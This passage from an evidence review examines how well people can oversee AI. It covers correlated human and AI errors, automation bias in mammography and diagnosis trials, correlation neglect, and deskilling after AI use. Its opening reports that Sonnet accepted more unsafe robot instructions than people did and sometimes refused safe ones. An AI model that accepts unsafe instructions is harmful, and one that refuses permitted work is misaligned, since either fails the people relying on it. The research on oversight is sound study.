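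People and Sonnet also made different kinds of mistakes on the robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions. Sonnet more often accepted unsafe instructions, while people more often refused safe ones. People rightly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet rightly refused 2 that people accepted. Sonnet rightly accepted 15 safe instructions that people refused, and people rightly accepted 1 that Sonnet refused. A single correlation figure doesn't show this difference, which matters if accepting an unsafe instruction does more harm than refusing a safe one.

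The figures don't measure how often people and AI fail together in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, which excluded the many tasks that models now do almost perfectly. They didn't pick individual questions for being easy for people and hard for models, or the reverse, so the correlation is more trustworthy than the failure rates. But the raters were not specialists, and stronger models than these two were available by the end of 2026.

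The three-person vote also increases the overlap between human and model mistakes, because it cancels out many individual mistakes and leaves the ones people share, which the model is more likely to make too. The results for single raters imply a phi of about 0.3 on the cultural questions, compared with 0.4 for the vote. Someone who checks an AI system alone may therefore make more mistakes than a committee would, but those mistakes may overlap less with the system's.

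### Overlap between whole subjects

Other researchers have compared average scores on whole tasks or subjects. El Assadi and colleagues ranked 19 combinations of task and language by how well people did and by how well nine language models did. The rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. For individual models, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.57.

This is modest evidence that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. Each combination had only 20 to 50 examples and one or two human annotators, all co-authors of the paper. The ranking also mixes three kinds of score that have no common scale. People and most of the models did worst on the emotion task, whose labels are doubtful, so bad labels may have produced part of the correlation.

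Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do better on the categories of simple questions where people did worse. Across 19 categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People scored 84% on questions about images and 76% on mathematical and symbol-handling questions. The 18 models averaged 83% on the image questions and 98% on the mathematical and symbol-handling ones.

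The way the researchers built the test explains some of this. They wrote questions that looked easy for people, and kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Four people then tried each of the 315 candidates, and the researchers kept those that at least three of them solved. After further checks, 136 questions remained, each with three variants. This procedure leaves out nearly everything that people and AI both find hard, such as problems that need an expert. The test can therefore show that models fail where people succeed, but not how often both fail in everyday work.

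The human scores also come from all 315 candidate questions, while the model scores come from the 136 that were selected. This difference probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the five models used to select the questions ranked the broad subjects in the same order on all 315.

On the remaining questions, difficulty for people did not predict difficulty for models either. Models averaged 89% on questions that all four people had solved and 93% on those that three had solved. But four people are too few to measure how hard a question is. If each person has a 90% chance of solving a question, all four will solve it only 66% of the time, so many questions in the two groups may be equally hard.

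Hardy used a much larger collection of data, combining 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short answers to exam questions. He measured how hard the marking was for people by how closely human markers agreed with one another. Difficulty for people had no observable effect on how well the models did, and some of the questions that people found easiest to mark were among the hardest for the models.

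However, all 890 results concern the same ten exam questions, so there are only ten levels of human difficulty to compare, and a real relationship could easily go undetected. But the studies judged the models by their agreement with human markers, and a model can't agree closely with markers who disagree among themselves. That alone should have produced some positive correlation, so its absence is more surprising. Hardy's comparison also concerns whole exam questions, so it doesn't show whether a teacher and a model misjudge the same child's answer.

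### Which correlation matters for oversight

The positive and negative findings can both be true, because a correlation between subjects and a correlation between individual cases measure different things. Imagine a test with 100 mathematics questions and 100 image questions, with error rates like those in *Humanity's First Exam* but an invented overlap:

| | People wrong | Model wrong | Both wrong |
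|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics questions | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 image questions | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| All 200 | 40 | 19 | 14 |

The subject that is harder for people is easier for the model, so the ranking of subjects is reversed. Yet people and the model fail together 14 times, when independent mistakes would produce about four joint failures. Phi is 0.43, almost the same as in the comparison by Shi and colleagues. A correlation between subjects can help an employer decide which work to give to people and which to machines, but a radiologist can't use it to predict whether the program will catch the particular tumour they are about to miss.

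The overlap between people's and AI's failures on individual cases is needed to tell whether the same cases are hard for both, but an average over all cases is not enough. Phi, the correlation between their results, can be high just because both get the easy cases right. Phi and excess joint failure can also be low among the hardest cases even when people and AI both fail on most of them. The safety of a check on hard cases therefore depends on the joint failure rate and the rescue rate among those cases, and one cannot calculate either rate from a correlation alone.

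None of the comparisons above is a good measure of whether cases that are hard for people are also hard for AI, because three or four answers per case aren't enough to distinguish a hard case from one where someone made a mistake. The mammogram trial had fifty readers per case and measured this directly, but only for one old program.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) graded questions in five areas, including addition, anagrams and science, by how difficult people would expect them to be, and then tested several families of language models on them. The models did better on questions that were easy for people. But even the largest models made errors at every level of difficulty, so users could not safely stop checking the answers to easy questions.

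Those models are now several generations old, and in at least one field, mathematics, how hard a problem is for people no longer predicts whether AI will fail on it. Kelly and colleagues' list of AI's gains in 2026 includes work on two problems that no mathematician had solved. AI made computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and produced a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers.

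Success on open problems can't show where AI fails and people succeed, because people haven't solved those problems. More effort can also overcome most kinds of difficulty in mathematics, since the statement of a problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. People fail because the search is too long or the argument too intricate, and a machine that can try thousands of approaches has an advantage there. But a blurred scan may not contain the answer, in which case more reasoning won't help. Progress in AI should therefore reduce the overlap between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI where people lack time, memory or knowledge, but it may leave the overlap intact where both lack evidence.

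## How wrong advice draws people into the machine's mistake

A person and a machine can both get a case wrong because it is hard for both of them, even if neither has access to the other's answer. Automation bias adds errors on cases the person would have got right alone.

### How a missing mark changes a decision

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, suggest three explanations for how a missing mark can lead a mammogram reader to miss a cancer. The reader may stop searching early because a scan without marks is usually healthy. Or the reader may notice a doubtful spot but be reassured by the missing mark. Finally, a reader who knows that the program will offer a second opinion may be more willing to call a doubtful spot healthy on the first look. If the program then marks nothing, the reader keeps that judgment and, despite following the instructions exactly,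 misses a cancer they would have caught alone.

Alberdi and colleagues looked for these effects in 5,839 reports from the British mammogram trial. Readers using the program were less likely to notice a cancerous spot, or to judge it malignant, when the program left it unmarked. They were more likely to examine a spot that the program marked, and they also treated it as more suspicious. So the marks affected judgement as well as search, although the makers intended them only to direct attention.

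Timing may matter too. Doctors deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

### Why hard cases should be most exposed

People have less reason to reject wrong advice when their own evidence is weak. Users also defer more to an output when it is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This suggests that wrong advice should do the most damage on hard cases.

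But wrong advice can only spoil an answer that would have been right. The damage per wrong output is the share of people who are right unaided, multiplied by the share of those who give way. Here are some invented numbers:

| Cases | Right unaided | Of those, give way | Right answers lost per 100 wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 4% | 4 |
| Hard | 50% | 40% | 20 |
| Nearly impossible | 5% | 80% | 4 |

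The damage should therefore be greatest on cases that are hard but that people could still get right on their own. If the machine is also wrong more often on hard cases, even more of the damage will occur there.

### Mammograms loaded with the program's mistakes

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports an early demonstration, which used mammograms from 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer. The program from the British trial had failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, leaving nine mammograms blank and marking only the wrong places on eleven. Twenty readers from the trial examined the set with the program's marks. They found surprisingly few cancers, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same set without marks, to check whether the cancers were simply hard to see.

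| Cancers | Found without marks | Found with marks | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marked correctly | 90% | 81% | −9 |
| 11 marked in the wrong places | 66% | 53% | −13 |
| 9 left blank | 46% | 21% | −25 |

The table shows both routes to a shared mistake. Readers who did not see the program's marks found 90% of the cancers it had marked correctly but only 46% of those it had left blank. The program could not have influenced these readers, so the gap comes from cancers that were hard for both the program and people to find. Readers who saw the program's output found only 21% of the cancers it had left blank, and this further drop may be an effect of the blank output. Six experienced readers later helped identify six cancers that were probably invisible on the films. With those excluded, the share of the cancers left blank that readers found still fell from 54% without the program's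 output to 33% with it.

The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the aided group may have been more reluctant to call anyone back. It called back 10% of the healthy patients, compared with 14% in the unaided group. Its detection rate for correctly marked cancers was also nine points lower, though that difference was not statistically significant. If the nine-point gap reflects a difference between the groups, the program's mistakes account for about 16 points of the drop on cancers it left blank and only 4 points of the drop on cancers it marked wrongly.

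Trusting a blank mammogram had been reasonable in the original trial, but it became harmful because the mix of cases changed. In each of the original sets, between 6 and 11 of the blank mammograms were healthy and only one or two showed cancer. In the new set, 9 of the 27 blank mammograms showed cancer. The researchers did not tell the readers about the change, and many seem not to have noticed. Of the ten aided readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful.

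### A chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that randomised the information radiologists received. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients and estimated the probability of each abnormality. They saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI program's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most saw each patient once. A group of 33 assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions, and another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

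The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the program's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The program's estimates made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when it was uncertain and gave probabilities in the middle of the range.

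The AI helped radiologists who were unsure in their unaided estimates and harmed those who were confident that nothing was wrong. This goes against the simple expectation about hard cases. People with weak evidence have little defence against bad advice, but they also have the most to gain from good advice, and this program was better than most of the radiologists.

Some of this second pattern could be a statistical artefact. A radiologist who gives an extreme estimate on one reading tends to give a less extreme one on the next, with or without AI. That alone would make AI appear to harm confident, correct radiologists and help unsure ones. Sorting by the program's estimate avoids this problem, so the finding that uncertain AI does harm is more reliable.

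### Counting the same evidence twice

An uncertain estimate from the program can make a radiologist less accurate than no estimate at all. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to *correlation neglect*, which means treating two opinions as independent evidence when they rest on the same information, in this case the X-ray that both the radiologist and the program used.

The mistake is easiest to follow in odds. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds of disease by how much more likely that evidence is in patients with the disease than in those without it. Suppose 20% of patients have a lung abnormality, or odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist looks at one patient's X-ray and estimates a 50% chance of an abnormality, or 1 to 1. The program's estimate is 40%, or 2 to 3.

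The program's estimate of 40% raises the odds of disease from the starting 1 to 4 by a factor of about 2.7. A radiologist who already puts the odds at 1 to 1 and treats the estimate as new evidence multiplies them by 2.7 and arrives at 73%. But if the estimate was based only on the smudge the radiologist had already seen, it adds no information, and the radiologist should stay at 50%. The estimate could even be evidence against disease. Suppose the program usually gives ill patients with such a smudge more than 40%, so that an estimate of 40% is half as likely for them as for healthy patients with the same smudge. The correct odds are then 1 to 2, or 33%, so the radiologist should have lowered the estimate instead of raising it.

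The radiologists in the experiment made this mistake and also gave the program too little weight. In the model that best fitted their estimates, they ignored the overlap and gave the program's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where 1 is full weight. In the example, these weights would take the radiologist from 50% to 56%, a smaller error but still in the wrong direction. In the data, radiologists' estimates rose on average when the program gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although they should have fallen. Giving good evidence too little weight reduces its benefit but cannot by itself make a decision worse, so the harm points to a failure to allow for overlap. Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this modelling in advance, so it is less secure than the randomised comparison.

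Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out what correlation neglect implies as AI improves. In their model, the person and the AI each see some of the available clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The precision of what everyone knows beforehand is τ₀, the precision of the person's own information is τH, and that of the AI's is τA. A higher precision means less error. The expected squared errors are:

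person alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τH)

AI alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τA)

person with AI = 1 / T + 2λτA / T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

The last term is the cost of the overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero. With τ₀ and τH both set to 1 and an overlap of 60%, the formulas give:

| AI's precision (τA) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | Impairment: the person does best alone |
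| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | Complementarity: the two do best together |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | Automation: the AI does best alone |

If the overlap is below half, even a weak AI helps, so there is no impairment regime. With these values of τ₀ and τH, if the overlap is above 75%, the person with AI is never the best option. The person alone is best until the AI becomes more precise than the person, and then the AI alone is best.

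These regimes describe average performance across a field of work, so they do not predict what happens on a particular hard case. The model also assumes that people give the AI full weight, which the radiologists did not do, and that they never learn to allow for the overlap.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can control when advice is wrong by planting errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them, chosen at random, received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

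The doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. But correct advice may have raised the comparison group's scores, so the trial does not show how far flawed advice lowered doctors' scores below what they would have achieved unaided. The main result also pools all six cases, so it does not show whether the effect varied with difficulty.

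The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that compared radiologists by experience. The advice came from a simulated mammogram program rather than a language model. The 27 radiologists graded how suspicious each mammogram looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

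Experience gave some protection here, but in the British trial the best readers seemed to lose the most on difficult cancers. Both results can be true, because experienced people may give in to wrong advice less often, while the most skilled readers have more right answers to lose on difficult cases. The trial's less discriminating readers missed most of the difficult cancers anyway.

Other experiments did compare wrong advice with unaided work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect (reviewed in *AI Consilium*, 2026).

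Wrong advice does not always do this much damage. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which an AI tool for lung pathology was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations, about a tenth of the tool's mistakes, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is far fewer than the planted errors in the mammogram experiment would suggest.

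### Separating influence from shared difficulty

One recent study contains enough detail to count both effects in the same decisions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an answer with citations from CORA, an assistant built on the language model Llama-4 Scout, and could change their own. Nobody planted errors, so the wrong answers were CORA's own. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report give this table:

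| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor wrong before seeing it | Doctor wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 171 (27%) | 67 (10%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 44 (48%) | 61 (66%) |
| All | 736 | 215 (29%) | 128 (17%) |

In 44 decisions, the doctors and CORA were both wrong before the doctors had seen CORA's advice, so CORA did not cause the doctors' mistakes. About 27 such decisions would be expected if their mistakes were independent. In another 17 decisions, doctors had the right answer but abandoned it after CORA gave a wrong one.

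Doctors abandoned a right answer in 17 of 48 decisions when CORA contradicted it, but in only 6 of 473 when CORA confirmed it. The study had no comparison group that simply took a second look at the questions, but the low rate when CORA agreed means second thoughts can't explain most of the 17.

Doctors who thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no such support. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and a doctor already inclined to switch may have read them more generously. Still, the difference suggests that citations offer little protection against a wrong answer when they seem to support it.

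### The cost of trusting AI too little

People might protect themselves by relying less on a tool they have seen fail. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

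The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. The comparison is rough, because success also depended on the participant's instructions to the tool. But it suggests that people adjusted their bids too little, and undervalued the good tool much more than the poor one.

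Failures on simple diagrams lowered bids no more than failures on complex ones. The averages were 23 and 25 cents, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected mistakes on simple tasks to put people off more because such mistakes are more surprising. The participants were members of the public judging diagrams, so professionals who know their own field may react differently.

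Professionals also disregard good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The result was better in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, where AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses whether it came before or after their own opinion. But *AI Consilium* notes that the doctors with AI still did not outperform the AI alone. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment, told Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* that fact-checkers sometimes overruled a program that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. They did worse on such statements than the program would have done alone, mostly because they overrated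 their own information.

A general warning against relying on AI can therefore do more harm than good. If the doctors in the study of CORA had ignored all its advice, they would have kept the 17 right answers they gave up, but they would not have corrected 110 of their own mistakes. They also rejected right advice in 61 decisions. If they had always followed CORA, they would have been right 87.5% of the time instead of 82.6%, but they would have repeated all 92 of its mistakes.

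Whether advice helps or harms accuracy overall depends on who tends to be right when the doctor and the AI disagree. The doctors accepted 64% of the right advice that could have corrected them and 35% of the wrong advice that could mislead them. At those rates, advice reduces accuracy only if cases where the doctor alone is right are at least 1.8 times as common as cases where the AI alone is right. Across all the questions in the study, the first kind was less than a third as common as the second. The ratio could be much less favourable for an expert working on cases that the AI handles badly. The six best readers in the British trial may have been in that position, since they found 40% of the difficult cancers unaided and the program found 27%.

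## Whether using AI weakens unaided skill

A doctor who gets wrong advice from an AI tool has only their own judgement to rely on. Months of using the tool may change how good that judgement is, and so how many of the tool's mistakes the doctor also makes.

### Lost skill, missing skill and low effort

People who do badly without AI after a period of using it may have lost a skill, may never have acquired it, or may be trying less hard. Their scores look the same in all three cases, so testing each explanation requires a different kind of study.

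Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone once had, so detecting it requires testing people without the tool before and after months of use. It also requires a comparison group that doesn't use the tool, because a change in the patients or the workload can otherwise be mistaken for a change in skill.

A beginner may improve while using AI, but less than they would have without it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title as the name for this problem. A before-and-after test would show the improvement but not the shortfall. To detect the shortfall, researchers have to randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI, then test both groups unaided.

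People who have just had instant answers may also give up sooner on work they can still do. A randomised experiment can detect this if researchers record how often people skip questions, then retest them after a break or with a reward for right answers. If the gap between people who used AI and those who didn't closes on the retest, the AI users had not lost the skill.

### A fall in unaided detection in Poland

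In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. AI programs help by marking possible polyps on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI program for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. They found adenomas in 226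 of 795 patients before the introduction (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Part of the fall may come from a change in the patients. Their median age was 59 in the later period, down from 62, and more of them were men. Younger people have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these differences partly cancel out, and adjusting for both left the result almost unchanged. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), and a ratio below 1 means lower odds of finding an adenoma. But Zhou (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that some differences between the patients probably remain. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients were having the procedure. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from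 their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

Zhou also objects that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out. Doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas, and there were nearly twice as many procedures in three months, which may have left less time for each. The fall in detection could reflect busier clinics, or doctors who had grown used to the program may have stopped looking as carefully. Separating these explanations would require at least the missing withdrawal times.

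The results from procedures done with AI add to the doubt about whether the earlier and later patients were comparable. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of AI's apparent benefit in other trials may come from doctors doing worse on the unaided procedures. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both fall.

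*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) relays a further objection, that the study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it looks. Adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20%, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure, but they are so rare that the confidence interval includes a loss of almost half of them.

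Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that the two centres with the highest starting detection rates owed part of those rates to luck, like the best readers in the British mammogram trial. That might explain why their rates fell the most, by 8.4 and 12.1 points, while rates at the other two fell by only 0.8 and 3.8. Luck is a poorer explanation of the average fall across all four, because nobody had picked the centres for their high rates.

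### No clear change in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor did a series of colonoscopies without AI, then a series with it, then another without it. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require lab analysis of the tissue.

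| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Procedures | 1,443, all unaided | 5,013, of which 3,274 unaided |
| What counts as detection | Any adenoma or cancer | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Later unaided procedures | On AI-free days, with AI in use on others | After the clinic removed the AI |
| Unaided detection, experienced | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
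| Unaided detection, inexperienced | – | 31.9%, then 36.3% |

Neither of the changes in Norway was statistically significant. While the AI was running, the inexperienced doctors' rate rose significantly, to 39.5%, but the experienced doctors' rate was 26.7%, which was no improvement.

The inexperienced doctors' rate of 36.3% in the last phase is not good evidence that they learned from the AI. Three of the seven, all with low detection rates, did only 14 to 25 procedures each in that phase. If every doctor had kept their starting rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%, because the better detectors did a larger share of the procedures. The patients in the last phase were also older, and the doctors had about 17 more months of experience. Both should raise detection, so they could hide a small loss of skill.

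For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). With a starting detection rate of 28.3%, that interval covers anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. If these doctors' true detection rate had fallen by three points, a study of this size would have found a significant difference only about a third of the time. So the Norwegian results are evidence against a lasting fall as large as the Polish one, but they don't rule out a fall half as large.

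The two studies' results may be compatible. A fall from 28% to 24% would be within the confidence intervals of both, if the two measures of detection change with skill in the same way.

The Norwegian measure ignores polyps under 5 mm, so it could miss a decline in doctors' ability to find small ones. AI adds most of its detections among small adenomas, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, so these may also be the ones that doctors stop looking for. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the program less, which would make them less likely to lose skill by using it. The program did not raise their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues report that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

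Pedersen and colleagues put most weight on timing. The Polish doctors were moving between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore be temporary. This would fit an experiment by Troya and colleagues, described by Zhou, in which people moved their eyes less while watching colonoscopy videos if a program was marking polyps. Doctors might keep this habit on days without AI but drop it once they stop using the program permanently. In a published letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with a reliable program may put less effort into spotting polyps and more into other parts of the procedure, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, for example through scheduled practice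 without it.

Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so neither can separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period.

### Learning to program with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment on learning a new skill. The participants were 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

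Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI did not make people significantly faster, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The widest gap was on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, and some of these errors forced them to understand how Trio works. The breakdown by type of question was exploratory. It is still worrying for oversight, because programmers need debugging skill to check an AI system's code.

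Results varied with how people used the assistant. Seven people who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as those without AI. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who wanted to learn may have asked better questions and studied the answers more closely.

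The experiment could not test for deskilling, because none of the participants knew Trio beforehand. It also lasted only about an hour, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so some of the gap could come from lower effort. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that write code with less human involvement to impair learning more, but did not test any.

AI does not always get in the way of learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with a detection program did better in later procedures than doctors with conventional training. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so the difference could easily have other causes. But the program could plausibly have helped, because marking a polyp shows beginners what to look for and still leaves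 them to judge and remove it. Beginners have little left to do when an assistant writes the code for them.

### Giving up sooner after help ends

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 Americans in total. Participants solved a series of problems, either alone or with a GPT-5 assistant that had been given each problem and, in the fraction experiments, the solutions too. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve unaided.

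| Experiment | People analysed | Right after using AI | Right without AI throughout | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI did significantly worse in all three experiments. They also skipped more problems, though not significantly more in the second.

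The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they used an unaided test at the start to decide whom to exclude. The groups then lost similar shares, and the gap shrank to six points.

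These experiments do not show deskilling in the usual sense, because adults don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. They may instead show reduced effort, since participants were paid the same whether or not their answers were right and could skip problems without penalty. But extra skipping can explain only about half of the gap in each experiment, even if people would have solved every additional problem they skipped.

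Missed practice probably explains some of the rest. The people without AI had just worked through a series of similar problems on their own, and in both fraction experiments one of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem. Among participants with AI in the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mostly used it to get answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. As in the programming experiment, people chose how to use the assistant, so asking for hints may not have caused the difference.

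Liu and colleagues tested people only right after removing the AI, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Researchers trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) later asked whether the same happens to pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation.

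Researchers put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental side of flying, such as navigating without a computer map and recognising failed instruments. In one test, the researchers disabled the automatic warnings and made every airspeed reading wrong, a fault similar to the one on Flight 447.

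The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying entirely by hand. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the mental tasks. This suggests that skill may depend on how closely people follow what the machine is doing, as well as on how often they do the job themselves.

Casner and colleagues had no test results from before these pilots began using automation. All 16 recalled thorough training in the older methods, but some may never have been very good at them. The sample is also small. Still, the pattern matches the earlier research, which tested each pilot before and after a break.

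### Whether the loss falls on hard cases

None of these researchers measured how difficult each case was for people working alone, so they can't tell whether lost skill is concentrated in hard cases. There is some reason to expect that it is. A doctor whose skill has slipped a little will still see a large polyp in the middle of the screen, and nobody sees one hidden behind a fold, so the additional misses should mostly be polyps that only a careful doctor finds.

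The available evidence, though weak, suggests the same. Pilots had more trouble diagnosing faults than steering, and the programmers' widest gap was in debugging. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to critics including van de Sande and colleagues, agreed that the loss might be greater for sessile serrated lesions, precancerous growths that take more effort to detect. But they had not counted these lesions in their detection rate, so this remains a guess.

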